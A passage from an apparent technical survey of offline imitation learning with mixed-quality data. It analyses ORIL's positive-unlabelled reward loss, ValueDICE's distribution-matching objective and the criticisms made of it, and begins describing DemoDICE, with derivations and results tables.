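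ORIL uses R itself, which lies between 0 and 1, as the reward, without taking its logarithm, so the identity no longer holds exactly. But if the two grips lead to different states, the rewards are 0.5/1.2 = 0.42 for the left and 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 for the right, so always gripping from the right is still best. CRR does not prevent this, because the critic assigns the right grip a higher value and the filter then lets through only right grips. CRR does prevent a move to a third grip that nobody has recorded.

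ORIL's reward cannot fall below zero, so a few poor steps on the way to a long run of expert-like states reduce the return only slightly. A log-ratio reward falls without limit as a state becomes rarer in the expert data, so a single visit to such a state can outweigh many good steps. The bounded reward therefore suits unlabelled data in which clumsy attempts sometimes succeed.

Leaving out the actions can also remove the bias between the two grips, because they earn the same reward if they end with the block in the same position. But it means the reward cannot distinguish a gentle grip from a forceful one unless the difference shows in later states.

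### The positive-unlabelled loss

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning avoids labelling the pool as negative. It relies on the fact that the average of any function f over the pool is a mixture of its averages over the two sources. Rearranging that mixture gives

(1 − κ) E_{d_S}[f] = E_{d_U}[f] − κ E_{d_E}[f]

The left side requires a sample of purely suboptimal data, which nobody has. The right side requires only the pool and the expert set. Setting f = −log(1 − R) and substituting into the loss of an ordinary classifier, with weight κ on expert data and 1 − κ on suboptimal data, gives the PU loss:

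L_PU(R) = κ E_{d_E}[−log R] + E_{d_U}[−log(1 − R)] − κ E_{d_E}[−log(1 − R)]

The last term cancels the penalty that the middle term wrongly applies to the expert data in the pool.

With unlimited data and the right κ, the best output is R = κ·d_E/d_U, the probability that a pool transition came from the expert. In the two-action example, this is 0.79 for the good grip and 0.01 for the bad one. Wu and colleagues wanted people to supply these probabilities as confidence scores. A state that only the expert visits now gets a reward of 1, so the earlier ceiling on its reward no longer applies.

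The plain classifier gave 0.83 and 0.06, close to these values and in the same order. If PU learning helps ORIL much, the benefit must therefore come from its behaviour with few samples. The two expert terms in the PU loss combine into −κ E_{d_E}[log(R/(1 − R))]. This pushes up the log-odds of an expert state with the same strength however high R is, whereas the push in the plain loss fades as R approaches 1. A network that gives similar images similar outputs will then also raise its output for pool images that resemble expert ones, which counteracts the false negatives.

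This constant push can also make the loss unstable. The user has to supply an estimate of the true share κ, written κ̂. In the two-action example, the total weight on −log(1 − R) for the good grip is 0.20 − 0.95κ̂, which is negative when κ̂ exceeds 0.21. Training can then reduce the loss without limit by pushing R towards 1. The true share is 0.167, so there is little room to overestimate it, and none if there are states that only the expert visits.

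A small expert set makes this problem worse because the network can memorise individual expert images. A memorised image does not appear in the unlabelled pool, so the weight on −log(1 − R) for that image is negative for any κ̂. The loss is then unbounded below even if the user has guessed κ exactly.

Żołna and colleagues set κ̂ to 0.5 in all their experiments and did not correct for this. Nine of their thirteen tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control tasks, where only about 18% of the episodes in the pool were good. An overestimate of this size does not necessarily ruin the ranking, because R cannot exceed 1. In the two-action example, the reward would approach 1 for the good grip and be 0.03 for the bad grip. But every state with a density ratio above 2 would get nearly the same reward, and a network that shares its weights across states may not converge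 to these values.

### Correcting the loss

The difference E_{d_U}[−log(1 − R)] − κ E_{d_E}[−log(1 − R)] is an estimate of a loss on suboptimal data, and a real loss of this kind cannot be negative. Xu and Denil therefore adopted a correction by Kiryo and colleagues, which stops the estimate from falling below a floor:

κ̂ E_{d_E}[−log R] + max(−β, E_{d_U}[−log(1 − R)] − κ̂ E_{d_E}[−log(1 − R)])

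The constant β is zero, or slightly positive to allow for noise in small batches. Once the estimate reaches the floor, lowering it further through memorisation no longer reduces the loss.

The correction does not compensate for a badly wrong κ̂. With κ̂ = 0.5 in the two-action example, the loss approaches its minimum when the rewards for both grips approach 1, provided that the good grip's reward approaches 1 faster. The loss is bounded, but the reward no longer distinguishes the good grip from the bad one.

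Xu and Denil found a similar pattern on the lifting task. The discriminator tended to classify every trajectory as a failure when κ̂ was low and as a success when it was high. At 0.5, it classified held-out successes and failures correctly, and the policy performed best. They chose the value by trial and report that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations. In their setting, the unlabelled data are the learner's own attempts, so the true share of successes also rises during training while κ̂ stays fixed.

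With this loss, GAIL came close to expert performance on lifting, where a version without image distortion learned nothing. On the harder task of stacking one cube on another, the corrected loss beat ordinary GAIL by a wide margin but did not reach the best possible performance. All versions did well on a simple walking task. Xu and Denil also changed the shapes of irrelevant objects between the demonstrations and the learner's environment, which gave the discriminator an easy way to tell the two apart. The corrected loss did better than ordinary GAIL in this test too.

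Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, use the corrected loss to train a preliminary discriminator. They then rank the pool's trajectories by average score and keep the lowest 80% as safe negatives. When the expert and the learner have the same body, they train the final discriminator on the expert set and these negatives with an ordinary loss. In their main tests on simulated robots, less than 5% of the pool came from the expert, so few expert trajectories should end up among the negatives. The same cut would mislabel many more in a pool that was half expert, because it would still label 80% of the trajectories as negatives.

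### TRAIL and the opening frames

Żołna and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no estimate of κ. It comes from TRAIL (task-relevant adversarial imitation learning), an earlier method that stops a discriminator from relying on details unrelated to the task. Nobody has done anything meaningful at the very start of an episode, so a reward model that can tell an expert episode from a pool episode at that point must be using something irrelevant, such as the lighting or the exact position of an object.

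ORIL's version of the constraint applies to the first ten observations of each episode. If the model's average output is higher on the expert's early observations than on those from the unlabelled pool, training subtracts the loss on these observations from the total, which pushes the model to stop distinguishing the two groups. Otherwise, training uses the ordinary loss.

This discourages memorisation without changing the labels on the rest of the pool. Successful endings in the pool still count as negatives, but the hope is that a model that cannot use irrelevant details will score them highly anyway. The constraint would be misleading if expert episodes started from more favourable positions, because the opening frames would then contain useful information.

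### ORIL's own results

The hardest tests were four block-handling tasks for a simulated Jaco robot arm, with 64 × 64 pixel images and 8,000 recorded episodes of 400 steps per task. For each task, Żołna and colleagues moved one in sixteen of the successful episodes into the expert set, which gave it between 161 and 298 episodes. They put the success rate at about 25%, but expert sets of that size suggest a rate between a third and 60%. κ̂ = 0.5 may therefore have been closer to the truth on these tasks than on the Control Suite.

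The returns on two of the tasks show what each component contributes. They are averages over three runs, and the highest possible return is 400.

| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| BC on all data | 103 | 210 |
| BC on the expert set | 181 | 129 |
| CRR, flat rewards | 58 | 208 |
| CRR, plain reward model | 173 | 232 |
| CRR, reward model with TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| CRR, reward model with PU loss (ORIL) | 214 | 257 |
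| CRR, true rewards | 312 | 300 |

Flat rewards give 1 to every expert state and 0 to every pool state, as a fully memorised reward model would. On Slide, they did worse than cloning all the data. The plain model, with image distortion and the split pool, tripled the flat-reward score but still fell slightly short of cloning the expert set alone, so the 7,811 unlabelled episodes had not yet helped. The PU loss added another 41 points. TRAIL matched the PU loss on Slide to within the variation between runs, but scored below the plain model on Stack banana.

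The false negatives therefore reduce performance in practice, and most of the loss seems to come from memorisation. Żołna and colleagues describe ORIL's performance as close to that of CRR with true rewards. ORIL reached 86% of CRR's level on Stack banana and 69% on Slide.

ORIL beat both forms of cloning on five of the nine Control Suite tasks, roughly equalled cloning all the data on three and fell behind on one. Cloning the expert set usually scored below 200 out of 1,000, since that set often held fewer than ten episodes. ORIL generally improved with more unlabelled data, but its results hardly changed when Żołna and colleagues moved 25% or all of the good episodes into the expert set instead of 10%.

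To test the effect of a worse pool, they also doubled the dataset for four tasks by adding episodes from low-performing policies, which roughly halved the share of good episodes.

| Task | ORIL, original pool | ORIL, poor data added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger turn hard | 406 | 446 | +10% |
| Fish swim | 518 | 448 | −13% |
| Humanoid run | 349 | 254 | −27% |
| Walker walk | 829 | 836 | +1% |

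Behaviour cloning on all the data got worse on every task, by 37% on Walker walk. ORIL performed about the same on two tasks and worse on the other two. Expert data hidden in the unlabelled set cannot explain those losses, because halving the expert share raises the upper limit on the classifier's odds. The critic and the filter are more likely causes, since the data contained twice as many transitions but no more good ones to copy.

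### ORIL as a baseline in later papers

ORIL did much worse when other researchers used it as a baseline between 2021 and 2023. The most extreme scores are in an early draft of Xu and colleagues' paper on weighting cloned actions by a discriminator's output. For each robot, they took ten expert trajectories, mixed three or six with 1,000 random trajectories, and used the rest as the expert set. The expert shares below are estimated from trajectory lengths, and the scores are raw returns.

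| Robot | Transitions in pool | κ | BC on all data | BC on the expert set | ORIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 23,720 | 0.13 | 314 | 1,200 | 49 |
| Hopper | 26,717 | 0.22 | 314 | 1,070 | 51 |
| Walker2d | 21,874 | 0.14 | 211 | 3,078 | 955 |
| Walker2d | 24,871 | 0.24 | 211 | 2,871 | 5 |
| Ant | 182,909 | 0.02 | 151 | 1,071 | 710 |
| Ant | 185,371 | 0.03 | 151 | 870 | 639 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,001,997 | 0.003 | 5,753 | 6,072 | 6,013 |
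| HalfCheetah | 1,004,994 | 0.006 | 5,753 | 5,875 | 6,110 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, ORIL did far worse than cloning the expert set alone. On HalfCheetah it scored about 6,000, but so did every other method in the comparison, including cloning all the data, so those two rows are weak evidence about the effect of mixed quality.

In the same draft, ORIL did better when the best trajectories from an existing dataset formed the expert set and the rest formed the unlabelled pool, which is how Żołna and colleagues built their data. With this split, it beat cloning the expert set in all three tests on Walker2d and all three on a simulated hand that turns a pen. But in two tests on HalfCheetah, its returns were 44 and 989, while cloning the expert set returned more than 4,300 in both.

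In *CEIL*, Liu, He and colleagues (2023) compared ORIL with their own method, which learns a compact code for expert behaviour and a policy that follows it. They used 20 expert trajectories and twelve D4RL pools. On the usual D4RL scale, ORIL's twelve scores total 624, compared with 755 for DemoDICE and 1,164 for CEIL. Yan and colleagues report that ORIL often diverged in their tests, which used a single expert trajectory and a pool containing about 4% expert data.

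False negatives cannot explain most of these failures. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ORIL averaged 81 on the four pools that were half expert, where false negatives should be most common, and DemoDICE averaged the same. ORIL scored lower than DemoDICE on the eight pools from partly trained policies, which contain few or no expert transitions to mislabel. On the "medium" pools, ORIL averaged 47 and DemoDICE 63. On the "medium-replay" pools, which hold all the data collected while training a policy to medium skill, ORIL averaged 28 and DemoDICE 45.

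The offline reinforcement learning algorithm is a more likely explanation. Liu and colleagues replaced CRR with TD3+BC, which maximises the critic's estimate while penalising the policy for deviating from the recorded actions, whether good or bad. CRR copies only the actions that the critic scores highly, so it can exclude most of a poor pool. TD3+BC also outputs a single action for each state, which can fall between two demonstrators' actions. The original ORIL policy is a mixture of five Gaussians and can represent both.

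Yan and colleagues tested the algorithm's contribution more directly. Their method uses a different reward formula from ORIL's, applies PU learning differently, and replaces reinforcement learning with weighted behaviour cloning. The weights depend on how expert-like the following states are. They swapped these components one at a time and found that removing reinforcement learning brought the largest gain and the new PU procedure the smallest. However, their ORIL baseline and that of Liu and colleagues build on the same published code, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence. Xu and colleagues do not name the algorithm used to produce the ORIL scores in their draft.

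Differences in the inputs seem to matter less. Liu and colleagues gave the reward model actions as well as states, unlike Żołna and colleagues. When they withheld the expert's actions and trained the reward model on pairs of successive states, ORIL's total fell modestly, from 624 to 555, and part of that drop must come from having no expert actions to copy.

The amount and kind of data matter more. Each of ORIL's original robot-arm datasets held 3.2 million steps, more than a hundred times as many as the Hopper and Walker2d pools in the draft by Xu and colleagues. A critic trained on about 25,000 transitions has little to generalise from. Those pools also combine a few expert trajectories with random behaviour and nothing in between, so they contain almost no examples of getting from a poor state to a good one. Xu and colleagues saw ORIL's performance fall during training on some tasks. They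 reported the score at the final step, whereas Żołna and colleagues averaged over the second half of training.

Liu and colleagues did not reproduce ORIL's tolerance of small expert sets either. Its total was 409 with five expert trajectories, 514 with ten, 445 with fifteen and 624 with twenty, while DemoDICE stayed between 751 and 769 across the same set sizes. Both Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues kept κ̂ at 0.5, although some of their pools contained almost no expert data. This mismatch makes it easy for the reward model to lower the uncorrected loss by memorising the expert set, and small sets are the easiest to memorise.

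The fixed pool can mislead ORIL even without any poor data. Liu and colleagues also ran ORIL on pools that consist entirely of D4RL's expert data. It scored 98 on Hopper and 92 on HalfCheetah, but only 14.5 on Walker2d, where DemoDICE scored 105. The demonstrations in D_E came from a different expert, which they had trained themselves. Two experts can walk equally well with different gaits, and a classifier that separates them rewards the learner for differing from the pool, even though every transition in the pool is of expert quality.

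## ValueDICE: matching the expert without an explicit reward

ValueDICE replaces ORIL's classifier, learned reward and reinforcement learning with a single optimisation over a policy and a critic-like function. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) presents it for a learner that interacts with the environment, but it can also run on stored data.

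### The replay-buffer substitution

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC), Kostrikov and colleagues also reduced the number of attempts that GAIL needs by an average factor of ten. They trained the discriminator on a replay buffer, which stores the learner's past attempts, so it mixes all the policies that appeared during training. Recovering GAIL's objective would have required weighting each stored pair by d_π/d_RB, where d_RB is the buffer's occupancy measure. That ratio is hard to estimate and makes training noisy, so they left it out and found that DAC still worked well.

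Without the weights, the discriminator estimates d_E/d_RB. The policy then gets part of its reward for differing from the stored data, as with ORIL's fixed pool. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) stresses that DAC does not guarantee successful imitation, especially when the buffer is far from the current policy.

The substitution does less harm in DAC than in ORIL, because the learner keeps adding its own recent attempts to the buffer. Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* that training still converges without the weights if the learner reuses only samples from its most recent policies. The number of those policies must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of training rounds. Under this condition, the benefit of more data outweighs the error from slightly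 outdated data. Other people's logs do not meet the condition, since none of them come from a recent version of the learner.

### Deriving the objective

ValueDICE minimises KL(d_π‖d_E), the divergence of the learner's occupancy measure from the expert's. Neither measure is known, so the derivation starts from an identity by Donsker and Varadhan, which expresses the divergence as a search over functions x(s, a):

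−KL(d_π‖d_E) = min_x log E_{d_E}[e^{x(s, a)}] − E_{d_π}[x(s, a)]

The best x is log(d_π/d_E), plus any constant. With the constant set to zero, the first term is log 1 = 0 and the second is the negative of the divergence. In the two-action example, suppose the learner chooses each grip half the time. Then x is log(0.5/0.95) = −0.64 for the good grip and log(0.5/0.05) = 2.30 for the bad one. So x works as a cost that is high for actions the learner takes more often than the expert does.

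The second average still requires samples from the current policy. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson remove it with a change of variables from DualDICE, a method for evaluating a fixed policy from stored data. They write x as the difference between the value of one step and the discounted value of the next:

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is an action that the current policy chooses there, and ν is the new function to learn. Write ν_t for its value at step t of an attempt. Since d_π weights step t by (1 − γ)γ^t, the average of x becomes

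(1 − γ) E[(ν_0 − γν_1) + (γν_1 − γ²ν_2) + (γ²ν_2 − γ³ν_3) + …] = (1 − γ) E[ν_0]

Every term except the first cancels. This is called telescoping, and it leaves only the starting states and the policy's first action. The full objective is

max_π min_ν log E_{d_E}[e^{ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)]}] − (1 − γ) E_{s_0∼p_0, a_0∼π}[ν(s_0, a_0)]

The first average uses expert transitions and the second uses recorded starting states. The policy affects the objective only through a_0 and a′, which a computer can sample without moving the robot. Unlike DAC, ValueDICE therefore does not need to use old attempts in place of current ones.

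A fully optimised ν equals the discounted sum of the costs log(d_π/d_E) along the learner's future path. The policy is trained to lower ν, which is the same as maximising the discounted sum of log(d_E/d_π). ValueDICE therefore has an implicit reward, but it doesn't estimate or maximise that reward in a separate step. In practice, training alternates small updates to ν and the policy, as GAIL alternates updates to its discriminator and policy. ValueDICE also treats every state in a trajectory as a starting state, since an expert should act well from any of them.

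Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson tested ValueDICE on simulated robots with ten random seeds. Given one expert trajectory, it matched or beat DAC on every task except Walker2d, while GAIL made no progress in the same number of steps. Given ten trajectories, it did better than DAC, but behaviour cloning could also match the expert. All the demonstrations came from experts, so these tests did not measure the effect of mixing in suboptimal behaviour.

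### Poor data in the expert set or in the buffer

If an engineer labels a mixed pool as expert data, d_U replaces d_E and the optimum is the same mixture that GAIL copies. A policy that cannot reproduce this mixture may behave differently from one trained by behaviour cloning. Liu and colleagues note that minimising the divergence in the direction ValueDICE uses favours one mode of the data, whereas the direction used in behaviour cloning aims to cover all modes. ValueDICE may therefore settle on one demonstrator's action instead of averaging two, but the objective does not ensure that this demonstrator is the expert.

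With a clean expert set, the pool can enter somewhere else. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson worried that a few demonstrations would lack variety, so they mixed a share α of replay-buffer data into both sides of the comparison. If an unlabelled pool replaces the buffer, the learner minimises

KL((1 − α)d_π + αd_U ‖ (1 − α)d_E + αd_U)

The corresponding objective is

max_π min_ν log E_mix[e^x] − (1 − α)(1 − γ) E[ν_0] − α E_{d_U}[x]

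where x is still ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)] and E_mix is the average over (1 − α)d_E + αd_U. Every term is again computable from stored data.

If α is below 1, the two sides are equal only when d_π = d_E, whatever the pool contains, so ValueDICE does not need an estimate of κ. Expert transitions in the pool appear on both sides, so at the population level they do not become false negatives as they do in ORIL. Unlike IC-GAIL, which also adds data to both sides, ValueDICE needs no confidence scores. ReCOIL later used a similar mixture.

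The extra data can teach the learner how to return to the expert's path. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson illustrate this with a ring of states in which the learner can move clockwise or anticlockwise. The expert data cover only states 0, 1 and 2. ValueDICE learned to head for states 1 and 2 from anywhere on the ring and then alternate between them, whereas behaviour cloning has nothing to copy in the other states. The learner can find out where moves from those other states lead only from additional data, such as practice or an unlabelled pool.

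### A weaker signal near the expert

Adding the same data to both sides makes them more alike, so the learner's mistakes have less effect on the loss. Suppose the learner is already close to the expert, with d_π = d_E + δ, and write M = (1 − α)d_E + αd_U for the expert's side of the comparison. The learner's side is M + (1 − α)δ, and the divergence is approximately

(1 − α)²/2 · Σ δ(s, a)²/M(s, a)

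Without the pool, it would be ½ Σ δ²/d_E. The learner makes up only a fraction 1 − α of its side, so the effect of a mistake on the log-ratio is scaled by 1 − α. A correction to the policy also changes only that fraction, which scales the gradient by 1 − α again. If the pool were entirely expert data, M would equal d_E and, to this order of approximation, the signal would be multiplied by exactly (1 − α)².

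In the two-action example, suppose the learner chooses the good grip 90% of the time instead of the expert's 95%. Good grips still make up 20% of the pool.

| α | Divergence | Relative to no pool | (1 − α)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0207 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.0084 | 41% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.0013 | 6% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.00006 | 0.3% | 1% |

The loss falls faster than (1 − α)² because bad grips are rare in the expert data but common in the pool. Once the pool has added many bad grips to both sides, a few more from the learner barely change the ratio between them. With α = 0.9, random variation between batches could easily hide what remains of the loss. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson used α = 0.1, which limits the problem but also limits the pool's influence, even if the pool is a thousand times larger than the expert set.

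### SoftDICE's objections

Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) raised three objections to ValueDICE in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*. One concerns the logarithm outside the first average. Training estimates that average from small batches, which biases the result downwards because the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of an average. If e^x is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the correct value is log 5 = 1.61, but estimates from batches of two average 1.35. Larger batches reduce this bias, whereas adding demonstrations without increasing the batch size does not.

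A second bias arises because the exponential contains an average over next states and actions, which the algorithm estimates from a single sample. This makes the exponential too large on average, and larger batches do not correct it. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson acknowledged both biases in their original paper, where they found that correcting the first made a negligible difference and that the simple estimate of the second was good enough on their tasks. Sun and colleagues are therefore right about the mathematics, but the biases may matter little on some tasks. The robots in these tests move almost deterministically, so next states add little randomness, and the second bias could be larger in a less predictable environment.

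Sun and colleagues also object to mixing the buffer into both sides. The divergence is convex, so

KL((1 − α)d_π + αd_RB ‖ (1 − α)d_E + αd_RB) ≤ (1 − α) KL(d_π‖d_E)

They conclude that the mixed objective is only a lower bound and does not guarantee that the learner recovers the expert. The inequality is correct, but the conclusion does not follow when some policy can match d_E exactly, because both divergences are then zero only at d_π = d_E. The optimum is therefore unchanged, as Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson claim.

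The objection is stronger when training stops short of the optimum, because the mixed loss can be small even when the divergence from the expert is much larger. In the table above, the same learner's loss is about 330 times smaller at α = 0.9 than at α = 0.

It is also stronger when the expert distribution consists of a few samples. The target is then the frequencies in those samples, and usually no policy can reproduce them exactly. For example, starting positions vary, and a recording that stops partway through a task does not satisfy the flow condition. Since neither objective can reach zero, different policies may minimise them, and the contents of the pool can affect which policy is learned.

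The effect is clearest for a state-action pair that is absent from the expert set. Without the pool, its cost log(d_π/d_E) is infinite if the learner ever visits it. With the pool, the cost is

log(1 + (1 − α)d_π/(αd_U))

Suppose α = 0.1 and the learner spends 5% of its time on the pair. The penalty is 0.64 if the pair makes up half the pool, but 4.51 if it makes up half a percent. The learner is therefore penalised less for mistakes that are common in the pool than for rare ones. The lower penalty helps when the pair is a good action that a small expert set happened to miss, but it applies equally to frequent errors. Mixed data can bias ValueDICE through the buffer when expert samples are few, even though the bias disappears at the population level.

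The last objection is that the sum does not telescope completely if an episode ends after T steps, which leaves a term of size (1 − γ)γ^T E[ν_T]. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ^T is 0.61 after 50 steps but only 0.00004 after 1,000, so the error should matter mainly when a robot falls early. ValueDICE uses DAC's marker for states where an episode has ended, but Sun and colleagues argue that this does not remove the error, because ν can still be non-zero in those states. In an exact calculation, the marked state could continue forever and the sum would telescope, so their criticism applies to implementations that cut the sum short.

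Their alternative, SoftDICE, replaces the KL divergence with the earth-mover distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Its objective starts from

min_π max_f E_{d_E}[f(s, a)] − E_{d_π}[f(s, a)]

where f may not change too steeply between nearby state-action pairs. There is no logarithm or exponential of an average, so small batches do not introduce the same biases. SoftDICE also drops future values when an episode ends and adds a bonus for random actions in expert states, with weight β. It needs no pool, but it would still copy a mixture if someone put one in the expert set.

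With one expert trajectory and no interaction with the environment, SoftDICE reached expert performance on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper within 50,000 updates. ValueDICE's performance dropped significantly as training continued on Ant and HalfCheetah, and no method matched the expert on Walker2d. Sun and colleagues suggest that biased gradients caused the drop. But in their ablation on Ant, SoftDICE's performance dropped similarly without the randomness bonus, even though its gradients did not have those biases. Adding the bonus to ValueDICE did not bring it up to SoftDICE's level either, so neither change alone explains the gain.

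Sun and colleagues criticised the buffer mixture, but they used the same mixture in SoftDICE, with α = 0.1, when they allowed practice in the environment. Practice generally improved ValueDICE too. Their experiments therefore do not show that the mixture is harmful at this weight.

### How much of ValueDICE is behaviour cloning?

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson reported that ValueDICE also beat behaviour cloning offline, with one trajectory and no replay data. Theory allows this on particular tasks, but shows that no offline method can improve much on behaviour cloning in the worst case. For any offline method that learns from m expert samples, there is a task on which its shortfall in return is at least of the order of |S|/((1 − γ)²m), up to the maximum possible loss. Behaviour cloning achieves this bound apart from logarithmic factors. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022)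 investigated why ValueDICE did better.

Their explanation is that, with α = 0, the offline objective covers only states that the expert visited. The connection is easiest to see with γ = 0, where ν equals x. Since every expert state also serves as a starting state, the objective reduces to

max_π −E_{s∼d_E}[KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_E(·|s))]

With finite data, π_E is the frequency of each action in the demonstrations. The policy reaches the maximum when it reproduces these frequencies, which is also the solution of behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues prove this for tasks with finitely many states and actions.

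ValueDICE can reduce to behaviour cloning offline, but they do not prove this for its usual γ of 0.99. They analyse a related method that minimises the sum of the absolute differences between occupancy measures. For this method, behaviour cloning is the only optimum when the data is one trajectory from a deterministic expert and the policy acts uniformly at random in unseen states. They conjecture that the result extends to other adversarial methods.

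Li and colleagues also changed one part of the comparison at a time. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and published learning curves instead of final scores. The table includes orthogonal regularisation, which penalises redundancy among a network's weights. Weight decay is a simpler penalty on large weights.

| Expert data | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 complete trajectory, offline | ValueDICE with γ = 0 instead of 0.99 | Can still beat plain cloning |
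| 1 complete trajectory, offline | ValueDICE without orthogonal regularisation (usual weight 0.0001) | Performs poorly |
| 1 complete trajectory, offline | Cloning with a small weight decay | Matches ValueDICE and nearly matches the expert |
| 1 complete trajectory | ValueDICE with practice in the environment | Little difference from offline |
| 10 trajectories, every 20th step kept | ValueDICE with practice in the environment | Fails, while DAC works |

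Plain cloning did well early in training and then got worse, a sign that it overfit the single trajectory. Regularisation prevents much of this overfitting in both methods, so ValueDICE's advantage does not seem to come mainly from matching occupancy measures.

The original comparison also used a weak design for behaviour cloning. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson gave the cloned policy the same regularisation as ValueDICE's policy, but it used shared layers to learn both an average action and the spread around it. Li and colleagues found that this design performed very poorly and replaced it with a network that predicts a single action.

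The benchmarks also suit behaviour cloning. The simulated robots move almost deterministically from a narrow range of starting positions, so a cloned policy that starts near the recorded trajectory can retrace it. For deterministic tasks with |S| states, H steps and m expert trajectories, the bound on cloning's shortfall from the expert is on the order of |S|H/m instead of |S|H²/m. The gap between ValueDICE and cloning could therefore differ on tasks with random transitions or more varied starting states.

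The failure with subsampled data is a more serious limitation. In a complete trajectory, the state after one recorded step is also the start of the next, so the data constrain ν at both ends of a step. If only every twentieth step remains, most next states never appear as starting points. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation, since ValueDICE lacks DAC's target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic that stabilises training. Picking isolated good transitions out of a mixed pool would create an expert set with the same gaps.

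ValueDICE is also sensitive to which algorithm trained the expert. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested it on HalfCheetah with experts trained by four reinforcement learning algorithms. It learned efficiently from an expert trained with TRPO, the algorithm used in GAIL, but did worse with the others. With an expert trained by DDPG, whose policy outputs one fixed action per state, it stopped improving after 50,000 steps and never matched the expert.

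### ValueDICE with mixed-quality pools

The most direct test of ValueDICE on mixed pools comes from the CEIL experiments, in which Liu and colleagues also tested ORIL. They replaced ValueDICE's replay buffer with the D4RL pools and kept α at 0.1. With 20 expert trajectories, the average scores over the four simulated robots are:

| Pool | ORIL | DemoDICE | ValueDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 28 | 45 | 49 |
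| Medium | 47 | 63 | 45 |
| Medium-expert | 81 | 81 | 43 |
| Expert | 70 | 103 | 47 |

ValueDICE's average score hardly changes with the quality of the pool, which is consistent with an optimum that does not depend on the pool. This stability makes it the best of the three on the medium-replay data, but it also gains almost nothing from better data, while DemoDICE's score more than doubles between the medium-replay and expert pools.

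The size of the expert set matters more. ValueDICE's total over the twelve pools that are not entirely expert data rises from 317 with five expert trajectories to 342 with ten, 398 with fifteen and 548 with twenty. Liu and colleagues also tested demonstrations from robots with a different torso length, while keeping the pool from the original robots. ValueDICE's total fell from 548 to 188, while DemoDICE's fell from 755 to 716. ValueDICE therefore seems to learn mainly from the expert set and little from the pool.

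The averages combine very different results across robots. ValueDICE scored between 51 and 84 on Hopper and between 75 and 91 on Ant, but never above 4 on HalfCheetah. Poor data cannot explain the HalfCheetah result, because the score was just as low with an entirely expert pool. One possible cause is that Liu and colleagues trained their experts with SAC. D2-Imitation also reports outperforming ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with SAC demonstrations.

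This evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues did not vary α, so their results do not show whether a larger share of pool data would help or whether the weaker signal would cancel the benefit. They also did not include behaviour cloning on the 20 expert trajectories alone, which would have shown whether the pool helped ValueDICE at all. More recent work tends to use other baselines. *DexDICE* (2026), which combines safe demonstrations, high-performing demonstrations and an unlabelled pool, compares its method with versions of DemoDICE and with methods that filter the data, but not with ValueDICE. *DemoDICE* replaces the game between policy and critic with a direct convex optimisation, which, according to its abstract, makes training substantially more stable.

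## DemoDICE and RelaxDICE: staying close to data that is mostly suboptimal

ValueDICE benefits little from an unlabelled pool because only a small share of its training data comes from the pool. DemoDICE, a method from 2022, relies on the pool much more. Its policy copies recorded actions from the pool, giving more weight to those that help it reproduce the expert's occupancy measure. To keep training stable, DemoDICE also pulls the learner towards the pool as a whole, even if most of the pool is suboptimal. RelaxDICE, from 2023, is designed to achieve the same stability with a weaker pull.

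### Why the learner stays near the pool

DemoDICE looks for the valid occupancy measure d that minimises

KL(d‖d_E) + α·KL(d‖d_U)

The KL(d‖d_E) term draws the learner towards the expert. The KL(d‖d_U) term penalises the learner for moving away from the pool, and the constant α sets the strength of that penalty.

The penalty KL(d‖d_U) is infinite if the learner spends any time on a state-action pair that the pool does not contain, so it keeps the learner away from unrecorded actions. Those actions probably caused GAIL to fail on ORIL's stored data. The pool also fills gaps in a small expert set, which is why *DemoDICE* uses it. For example, if a block slips while the arm is lifting it, a pool of clumsy attempts probably contains many examples of what happens next.

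Reversing the sign of the objective and rearranging it gives

−KL(d‖d_E) − α·KL(d‖d_U) = E_d[log(d_E/d_U)] − (1 + α)·KL(d‖d_U)

The log-ratio reward on the right has the same fault as ORIL's fixed pool, because it also rewards the learner for differing from the pool. Subtracting KL(d‖d_U) once cancels that incentive exactly. Subtracting the extra α·KL(d‖d_U) rewards the learner for resembling the pool. The bias towards the pool comes entirely from α, since with α = 0 the learner would match the expert.

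Yu and colleagues explain why a positive α might still be useful. Theoretical work on offline reinforcement learning suggests that a weaker penalty requires more data and leaves a larger final error. With a very small α, the policy may also drift to actions outside the data.

### From a classifier to a policy

Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, set out the method in a compact form. It has three steps:

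1. Train a discriminator on the expert set and the pool, and use its output c to compute the pseudo-reward r = log(c/(1 − c)), an estimate of log(d_E/d_U).
2. Fit a function of the state, ν(s), by minimising (1 − γ) E_{s∼p_0}[ν(s)] + (1 + α) log E_{d_U}[exp(A(s, a)/(1 + α))], where A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s).
3. Clone the pool with a weight of w = exp(A/(1 + α)) on each transition, by minimising −E_{d_U}[w log π(a|s)].

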